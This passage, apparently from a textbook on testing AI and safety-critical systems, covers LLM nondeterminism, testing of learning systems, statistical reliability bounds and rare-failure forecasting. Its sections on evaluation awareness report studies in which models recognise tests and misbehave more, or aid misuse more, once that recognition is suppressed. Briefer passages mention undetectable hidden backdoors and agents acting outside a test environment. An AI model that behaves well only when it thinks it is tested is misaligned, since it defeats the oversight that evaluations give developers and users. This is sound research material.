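Testing theory assumes that a tester can reset the system and get the same outputs from the same inputs, that the system does not change after the test, and that it behaves the same way in a test as in use. The braking controller meets all three assumptions because its table never changes and nothing in it depends on who supplies the reports, but a language model can violate any of them.

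### Getting the same answer twice

The W-method and L* restart the system before every input sequence, and L* treats any difference in the answers as a difference in state. A language model with fixed parameters seems to suit both methods well. Starting a new conversation resets it. Services normally pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but a tester can set the *temperature* to zero so that the program always picks the most probable token. The same question should then always give the same answer.

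In practice, a language model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request. The AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

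The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

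Thinking Machines found that a language model's answer to the same input can vary with how many other people are using the server. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. In effect, the system has an extra input that the tester neither controls nor sees. Many engineers attribute the variation to the parallel cores of graphics chips, which may finish their work in a random order, but the calculations normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size.

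This makes rare failures hard to reproduce. If a fault occurred only in answers like the eight that began differently, ten repetitions would miss it 92 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 370 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. These numbers assume independent runs, but repetitions sent during one quiet hour probably have similar batch sizes, so they may reveal little about a busy server. Pioco's statistical tests have the same weakness, since they require every run to follow the same distribution.

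Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to be *batch-invariant*, meaning they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had done little to optimise the new version. A different chip or software version may still change the results.

Batch-invariant computation therefore returns a single answer for each input, as L* requires for its output queries. But if the testers use it and the public service does not, the testers examine one answer while users may receive any of 80. The test results apply to the service only if it runs the same calculation with the same settings.

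Testers sometimes also need to put a system into a particular state, such as the fiftieth step of a long task. A shortcut for language models is *prefilling*, in which testers write the model's earlier turns themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish inserted or edited turns from their own at rates above chance, perhaps from cues such as style and formatting. A model may also resist the course of action in the inserted turns or disown them. Prefilling may therefore put the model in a different state from the one it would have reached by itself, much as some autopilots behaved differently when started in the middle of a manoeuvre.

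### Testing something that keeps changing

Some systems continue to learn while people use them, so the model that passed a test on Monday may no longer exist on Friday. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, propose testing the program that does the learning instead of any one model it produces. Their requirement has the form

for every D in Scope: P₁(D) ⇒ P₂(M_D)

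where D is a sequence of training examples, Scope contains all the sequences the program might meet, and M_D is the model it builds from D. For instance, if none of the routes in a robot's training data uses a certain corridor (P₁), the resulting model should not send the robot through that corridor (P₂).

They applied this to a program that assembles small applications from whatever software components are nearby and learns which ones the user accepts. One of their test scenarios has three rounds. In the first, a user can book a meeting room by text, voice or touch, and chooses voice. In the second, voice is unavailable and she chooses text. In the third, voice is available again, and the program passes if it proposes voice.

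Each scenario covers a single training history. With three options per round, ten rounds allow 59,049 histories of choices, and Demougeot and colleagues rely on domain experts to select the important ones. The method still needs a test hypothesis, but the hypothesis is now about training histories instead of single inputs. Failures are also harder to interpret, because some learning programs try an option that looks second best in order to learn more about it.

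Testing can change a system with learned components. If learning stays on, the third test runs on a model that has already learned from the first two. Testers can avoid this by saving a copy of the model before each test and restoring it afterwards.

An agent with a memory changes even if its parameters do not. Suppose an assistant keeps notes between tasks, and the notes include a user's instruction to delete files without asking for confirmation. A tester who starts with empty notes will not see the effect of that instruction. The notes are part of the assistant's state, so clearing them returns it to a state that most users' assistants are in only on the first day of use. Testers could start from copies of real notes instead, but those cover only histories that have already occurred.

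Providers also replace the model behind a service with a newer version. *Regression testing* means testing a system again after a change. For ordinary deterministic programs, if a test never runs the changed code, its output cannot change, so the old result remains valid. Suppose a programmer edits only the controller's rules for the warn mode. Of the eight tests in the earlier W-method suite, "clear, clear" and "clear, obstacle" never use those rules, so only the other six need repeating.

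This rule saves no work when developers retrain a neural network, because retraining usually changes most of the parameters and every test uses them. The tester can still reuse the test inputs, labels and metamorphic relations, but not the old verdicts.

The old outputs remain useful for comparison. Suppose both versions of the pedestrian network fail on 100 of 10,000 pictures. The new version may have corrected 60 of the old failures and introduced 60 others. Testers would miss these 120 changes if they compared only the totals, so they need to compare the outputs picture by picture. For numerical outputs, they can use the transference theorem to carry old scores over to the new version.

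Results that did not depend on the network also remain valid for the unchanged parts of the system. The model checker proved the braking requirement for every possible sequence of reports, so the proof still holds when a new network supplies the reports. The system's inputs may change even if the system does not, which can affect the validity of any statistical estimate.

### When a system recognises a test

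Suppose a system fails with probability p in ordinary use, but recognises a test with probability q and then always behaves well. Its failure rate in tests is

(1 − q) × p

A true failure rate of 5 per cent thus appears as 1 per cent if q is 0.8. Running more tests only makes the 1 per cent estimate more precise. A tester who knew q could correct for it, but the corrected rate is very sensitive to q. An observed rate of 1 per cent implies a true rate of 2 per cent if q is 0.5, and 10 per cent if q is 0.9.

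For this calculation, a system counts as recognising a test if its behaviour depends on features that are more common in tests than in use, whether or not it intends to deceive. The uniformity hypothesis then fails because test inputs and ordinary inputs form two classes, and the tester has sampled only one.

Recognition may also have no effect, or the opposite one. If p′ is the failure rate after the system recognises a test, the tester observes

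(1 − q) × p + q × p′

If p′ equals p, the observed rate is correct whatever the value of q. If a model takes more risks in an obvious simulation, where nothing is at stake, p′ may be larger than p. With p at 5 per cent, p′ at 10 per cent and q at 0.8, the observed rate is 9 per cent. A tester therefore needs to know how often a system recognises tests and how much recognising them changes its behaviour.

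### How often models recognise tests

Most measurements give a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The usual score, *AUROC*, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

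*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

The scores depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model separately. They also found that 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model wrote the replies. All the models rated replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so including many of these replies among the real transcripts makes the two groups easier to separate.

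None of these scores measures q, because a model might separate the two groups when asked but otherwise show no sign of distinguishing them. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what the models would do unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly.

A tester can also look for remarks about testing in the text a model writes while working on a task. This can give a very different picture, as figures from the UK AI Security Institute show. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report them for two successive versions of Claude Opus:

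| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only spontaneous remarks would suggest that the newer version recognised fewer tests. The choice of measure also greatly affects the correction. If Opus 4.6 failed 1 per cent of its tests and q were 2.3 per cent, the true failure rate could be at most 1.02 per cent. If q were 45.5 per cent, it could be as high as 1.8 per cent. Neither percentage is quite right for q. The lower figure may miss tests that the model recognised without saying so, while the higher one may include judgements that were prompted by the later question and played no part in the original answer.

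The count of remarks about being tested also depends on which text the tester can read. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts in one experiment, but in only 2.6 per cent of the summaries. The count also shows no steady trend between versions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

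Researchers have therefore examined the networks' internal values. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes these values as input, for each of six open models. At its best layer, every probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention testing, with correlations below 0.19.

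### Recognising tests or recognising their format

Such probes may detect the format of a prompt rather than whether it is a test, because many standard tests consist of multiple-choice questions, which people rarely put to a chatbot in ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this on a model with 8 billion parameters by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests, but it classified none of the test prompts written in a conversational style as tests.

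Devbunova's second probe, trained on both purposes in both formats, misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational tests. This suggests that the network's internal values contain information about more than the format. But the conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

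Nayan, Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), when they asked models directly whether conversations were tests or real. Of 37 open models, 24 could tell the difference better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, where the format no longer reveals the answer, the best score was 0.622. One version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

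The same confusion may explain a disagreement about model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes and found that recognition of evaluations grows with model size according to a power law. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, and that training models to follow instructions had a larger effect. The growth with size may partly reflect larger models representing formats more distinctly.

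Sensitivity to format is still a problem if the format changes the model's behaviour. A model that is more careful with multiple-choice questions will look safer than it is in a multiple-choice test, whether or not it has any internal representation of a test. The objection weakens claims about what models know, but it does not show that p′ equals p.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when an added sentence stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it stated that the situation was real. Both sentences may make a model more cautious, so although the lower rate with a grader fits the idea that models behave better in a test, the experiment does not isolate an effect of recognising tests.

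Other experiments change the network instead of the prompt. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often.

Anthropic found smaller effects for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the internal signs that the model recognised a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might therefore take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than in its tests.

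Anthropic also offered the more benign explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices misuse. If so, the model would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same internal signs on recordings of real misuse. If the signs were as strong there as in tests, and suppressing them had the same effect, p′ and p would probably be similar for misuse.

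These experiments make it plausible that p′ and p differ for some kinds of misbehaviour, but they do not provide a general correction. Developers can try to reduce q instead. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. However, such instructions are part of how the model works, so if the public version has them, a tester who removes them is examining a different system.

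More realistic tests cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of black-box testing will detect. Testing theory also assumes that the system cannot reach the tester or the scorer. This assumption did not hold in a July 2026 evaluation, where agents acted outside their test environment.

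## How far statistics can carry a test result

A tester who cannot justify any test hypothesis about a network can still draw test inputs at random and count the failures. The count supports an upper bound on how often the system fails on inputs drawn in the same way. This requires neither uniform classes nor a limit on the number of states. But the test inputs have to be a fair sample of the inputs the system receives in use, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining such a sample.

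### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the pedestrian network fails on a random picture with probability p. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a network this bad to pass with probability at most α solves (1 − p)^n ≤ α and gets

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and α = 0.05, this comes to 29,956 tests. For small p, the number is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. If the network passes every test, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 0.0001, because a network at or above that limit would pass them all at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular network meets the limit need not be 0.95, since it also depends on what the tester knew about the network beforehand.

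The rule often rejects good systems. A network with half the permitted failure probability passes all 29,956 tests only 22 per cent of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for a fairer rule that tolerates some failures. This rule requires about 315,000 tests to keep the risk of rejecting that network and the risk of accepting one at the limit to 5 per cent each.

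A camera that records ten pictures a second takes 30,000 in 50 minutes, but neighbouring pictures are almost identical, so one drive provides far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. The passes also count only for the version of the network that was tested, so if the developers retrain it after a failure, they must start counting again from zero. If the oracle misses a tenth of the failures at random, the same passes support only a weaker limit of 0.00011.

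For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of individual tests. To support the rate of 10^-8 failures an hour that Sifakis gives for safety-critical tasks, the system has to run for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without failing.

### Rates too low to test

Such requirements can be reasonable. Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures an hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets the requirement.

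Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers an aircraft system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

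They also examine two shortcuts. The first is for engineers to repair each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs cause failures more and more rarely.

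The other shortcut is to let three separately written versions of a program vote. If each fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in 10^12. At one input a second, that is about 10^-8 failures an hour, and engineers can realistically test each version to the one-in-a-million rate. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem. Three networks trained on similar pictures seem even less likely to fail independently.

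Systems that rarely receive inputs need much less testing time. Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected testing time of 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time control systems typically process inputs many times a second.

Simulation has also weakened the objection about time. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would complete 300 million hours of driving in 300 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011) accept that fast computers make very extensive testing feasible, but argue that doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then limit what can be claimed. They also deny ever proposing a fixed number below which no failure rate can be shown. For a network, the main doubt would be whether simulated images cause the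 same errors as real ones, which more hours of simulation would not settle.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the tester knew before the first test. Bayesian statistics instead starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is

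((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For a tester with no relevant prior knowledge, the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another 10^9 hours, it must already have run for 10^9 hours without failing.

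A strong prior shortens the test, but then the claim rests almost entirely on the prior. If a is 1, the prior has the same effect as b hours of failure-free running before the test. To reach an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the tester has to start with b = 999,000.

Littlewood and Strigini consider what could justify such a belief, including the development method's track record. If the method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the tester knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 per cent after ten successes. Even this estimate depends on the new product resembling the earlier ones, and they found no accepted way to measure resemblance between programs.

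In 2011 they recommended paying more attention to the probability that a program has no faults at all. A faultless program never fails, so evidence that a program is probably faultless can support claims that no feasible test could. This approach suits the braking controller, which has six states and a proved requirement, but it does not help with the pedestrian network, because nobody believes that a network recognises every pedestrian.

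Experts can also combine different kinds of evidence into a single judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explores cautious ways to use uncertain judgements. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. There is then a 1 per cent chance that the system is worse, and in the worst case it always fails. Without further knowledge, the safe figure for the failure probability is therefore just over 1 per cent, about a thousand times the expert's limit of one in 100,000.

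### Checking a formula on simulated runs

*Statistical model checking* uses random testing to decide whether a temporal logic formula fails with more than a given probability. The tester simulates the car with random weather, traffic and sensor noise, and checks the formula on each run. An example is the earlier requirement that the gap to the pedestrian stays at least one metre for ten seconds. The formula needs a time limit because a simulated run has to end. The method avoids state explosion because it doesn't build a state graph, and the network can run inside the simulation just as it does in the car.

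Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed in 2002 to let the results determine the number of runs, using a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable failure probability p₁ and an unacceptable one p₀. After n runs with f failures, the tester calculates how much better p₀ explains the results than p₁:

ratio = (p₀ / p₁)^f × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))^(n − f)

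If the tester allows a 5 per cent risk of each kind of wrong verdict, the system fails the test once the ratio reaches 19 and passes once it falls to 1/19.

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.01, each failure multiplies the ratio by 10 and each success multiplies it by 0.991. If no run fails, the system passes after 326 runs. One failure in those runs delays the pass to run 581, and the test rejects the system if it fails twice in the first 185 runs. A system with failure probability p₁ has a 72 per cent chance of passing after 326 runs, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks needs 628.

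A system whose failure probability lies between p₁ and p₀ may get either verdict. Testing for very low failure rates still takes many runs: with p₀ = 10^-8 and p₁ = 10^-9, a system needs at least 327 million to pass. The simulator also needs a probability for everything that can vary. If the model leaves open whether another driver gives way, someone has to decide how often drivers give way.

### Bounding the error on the next input

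Conformal prediction, used earlier to bound how far a real car departs from its simulation, also works for a classifier. The tester runs the network on k labelled pictures and scores each result, for example as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. Using the same ranking rule as before, the tester picks one of these scores as the threshold for a miss rate of δ. For each new picture, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

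With k = 999 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score. Suppose it is 0.8 and the network gives a new picture probabilities of 0.7 for "clear" and 0.3 for "obstacle". The scores are 0.3 and 0.7, both below the threshold, so the system outputs both labels, and the car can slow down in case there is an obstacle. The correct label is among the outputs with probability at least 99 per cent, however poor the network is, but a poor network outputs both labels more often.

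The guarantee requires the new picture to be *exchangeable* with the calibration pictures, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. This condition holds when all the pictures are drawn independently from one distribution, but fails when the calibration pictures are from summer and the new one is from winter.

The 99 per cent is also an average, both over new pictures and over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration pictures, the actual miss rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent in nine calibrations out of ten. The rate may also be far higher at night than by day. Separate thresholds for day and night would correct this, but differences between groups that nobody has thought to separate would remain. A miss rate of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 calibration pictures, because with fewer the system has to output every label every time.

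### The operational profile

The *operational profile* of a system is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. Random tests, simulated runs and calibration pictures all have to follow it. Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of a wrong profile with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another reverses the mixture and reports 86 per cent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

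The profile is much harder to write down for a driverless train. Wiesbrock's proposal, from September 2026, starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of everything that can occur in the conditions under which the system has to work (its *operational design domain*). For a railway, the list includes types of line, curves, signals, weather and people near the track. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind, and every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Wiesbrock then assigns each combination a probability.

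There are far too many combinations of properties to assign each one a probability by hand. The modeller instead specifies how common each property is on its own and describes dependencies with simple functions, for example that fewer pedestrians are out when it rains. An algorithm calculates the joint probabilities from these. Testers can then draw situations at random, build them in a simulator and apply the usual sample-size formulas.

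The proposal also adapts the uniformity hypothesis. The modeller keeps dividing classes until the failure *rate* is probably the same throughout each class, so adversarial examples no longer contradict the hypothesis. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic system but argues that even a rough profile is better than none.

Testers can also use the profile to reuse old results. They weight each class by its share in use divided by its share in the tests, which turns the first tester's 94 per cent into the correct 90.7. But the result depends heavily on only 100 dogs, so the estimate from the 1,000 weighted tests is about as precise as one from 335 tests in the right proportions. Weighting also can't correct for a class that is missing from the old tests.

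Even with a correct profile, an average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a system may miss at most one person in 10^8. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10^-10 and people with dark skin at 2 × 10^-8, so if the groups are equally common, the average is about 10^-8. Testers should therefore apply the limit to each group separately, which requires a full set of tests for each.

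Actual use can also drift away from the profile. Suppose the pedestrian network misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 5 per cent at night. If 10 per cent of the test pictures are taken at night, the measured miss rate is 0.59 per cent. In winter, when half the driving is at night, the actual rate rises to 2.55 per cent, although the network has not changed.

Two bounds apply when the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in the tests. If no input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most r times that in the tests. Here r is 5, and the miss rate rose by a factor of 4.3. If some inputs are missing from the tests, r is infinite, and the tester must instead take the failure probability in the tests and add the largest error that the profile makes in the probability of any set of inputs. If the profile omits a situation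 that makes up one input in 10,000, and the system always fails there, the true failure probability is at least 0.0001, whatever the test results. A claim of 10^-8 therefore requires a profile that is accurate to about 10^-8. No railway or road has a profile that accurate, and I expect this to rule out most such claims even with unlimited simulation.

### Certificates for random prompts

For a language model, the tester can define the profile instead of trying to discover it. Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign specifies a distribution of prompts, draws a sample, has a judge assess the answers, and calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability. For example, 10 failures in 100 prompts give a 95 per cent interval from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. The interval holds for any model, including one whose inner workings its provider keeps secret, as long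 as the judge is right and the draws are independent.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), the group extended this to conversations. They built a graph linking dangerous questions with similar meanings and generated conversations by following random paths through it. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer was as high as 70 per cent.

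Such a certificate covers only the distribution the tester specified. A few hundred prompts also support only a weak claim. If none of 250 prompts causes a failure, the tester can claim only that the failure probability is below 1.2 per cent, which is little assurance for a service that answers millions of questions.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by measuring a probability instead of a pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million attempts. They call this the prompt's *elicitation probability* and study how its highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. Writing Q for the value that one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

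ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln Q)

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^-6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and about 0.017 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per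 cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these experiments, the "behaviour" was one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per prompt and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behaviour. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

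The straight line is a test hypothesis about the tail of the distribution. It would fail for a model that behaves well except on prompts containing a secret phrase, because the ten riskiest ordinary prompts reveal nothing about the phrase. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis true by fine-tuning agents so that this forecasting method predicts their highest risks better.

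When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability by sampling whole answers takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with *importance sampling*. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, samples from the copy, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives an answer 100 times in 1,000 and the weight is 10^-5, the estimated probability under the original model is 10^-6. A thousand samples from the original would almost certainly contain no such answer.

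### Estimates from inside the network

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the prompt random and the answer deterministic. They gave small language models with one, two or four layers random sequences of tokens, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next one. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To find the true values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

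Two of their methods use importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the token. Another doesn't need to find such an input. It splits the network's last internal values into two parts, one of which pushes towards the target token, and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

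Importance sampling tended to do better than the internal method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the internal method because the search for a triggering input may fail, and probably would for a well-hidden secret phrase.

Wu and Hilton's scoring penalizes low estimates more than high ones: the penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often gives zero when the search finds nothing, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those values in practice. The objection is fair and makes the original comparison somewhat hard to interpret.

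Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite when the estimate is zero and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. Nine stages that each keep one sample in ten reach an event with probability 10^-9. When the scoring penalized high and low estimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When it penalized low estimates much more, the method of recombining parts could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the better mistake in a safety test. But these models have at most four layers, and the rare event is a single token, which is much simpler to define than a harmful answer.

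### Attackers do not sample

A failure probability of 10^-9 may come from a single prompt that the test distribution produces once in a billion draws. An attacker who finds this prompt can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason for studying such rare outputs. In the earlier formula, r is then a billion, so the limit is a billion times 10^-9, or 1, which rules nothing out.

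An average failure rate can rule out every failing input only if it is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. This is possible for a controller with six states. For a language model with 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, no sample could establish a rate that low.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from the same source, but not one who reads each refusal and changes the next prompt accordingly. Similarly, a certificate's upper bound of 1 per cent applies only to attackers who choose their prompts the way the tester did. But a lower bound of 70 per cent means that attackers can succeed at least that often, because they can copy the tester's distribution.

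## Model checking control systems with learned components

Knowing a neural network's output for each picture is not enough to tell whether the car is safe. A missed pedestrian may do no harm if the network detects the pedestrian in the next picture, while a small steering error may grow because it changes what the camera records next. The car, its surroundings, the network and the controller form a *feedback loop*, in which each output affects later inputs. Engineers check the whole loop by modeling the environment, adding the learned component or a simpler stand-in to the model, and examining how the combination behaves.

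How engineers model a learned component depends mainly on its inputs. A network that receives a few numbers, such as speed and distance, can be included in the model unchanged. If the environment has a manageable number of states, it is enough to know what the network does in each one. For a network that receives camera images, engineers usually have to use measured error rates instead.

### Following all runs at once

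Suppose a network controls a car's acceleration and receives its speed and the distance to the car ahead. Nobody knows the starting values exactly, so there are infinitely many possible runs. *Reachability analysis* follows them all together. It begins with a set of starting states, such as all speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s combined with all distances from 79 to 100 metres, and repeats three steps for every decision the network makes:

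1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the set, for example by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take.
2. Solve the equations of motion for all these commands up to the next decision, and enclose every resulting state in a new set.
3. Check whether any state on the way could be unsafe.

If the sets never touch the unsafe region, every run from the starting set is safe for the period covered. If they do touch it, the result is inconclusive, because the sets usually include states that no real run reaches.

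These extra states accumulate. Suppose a quantity x should settle at zero. At each step the network outputs x/2, and the system subtracts this from x. If x starts between 1 and 2, it lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step. A tool that stores only ranges records x as between 1 and 2 and the output as between 0.5 and 1. It has to allow for the smallest x occurring with the largest output, although this never happens, so it computes a range from 0 to 1.5. The computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, while the real one halves. After ten steps the computed range is about 58 wide and the real one about 0.001.

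Better tools store how the network's output depends on the state. If a tool records that the output is x/2, give or take 0.05, then the next x is also half the old one, give or take 0.05, and the width of its range shrinks towards 0.2. But a network is roughly linear only over a small set of states, so the margin grows with the set, and once the set is large, the wider margin enlarges it further. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps, but halving the range of each of 12 variables already produces 4,096 boxes.

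A *barrier certificate* proves safety without following the system's runs. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is positive. Therefore no run, however long, can reach an unsafe state.

For a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and must stay at least one metre from a standing obstacle, one candidate is

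B(d, v) = v²/10 + 1 − d

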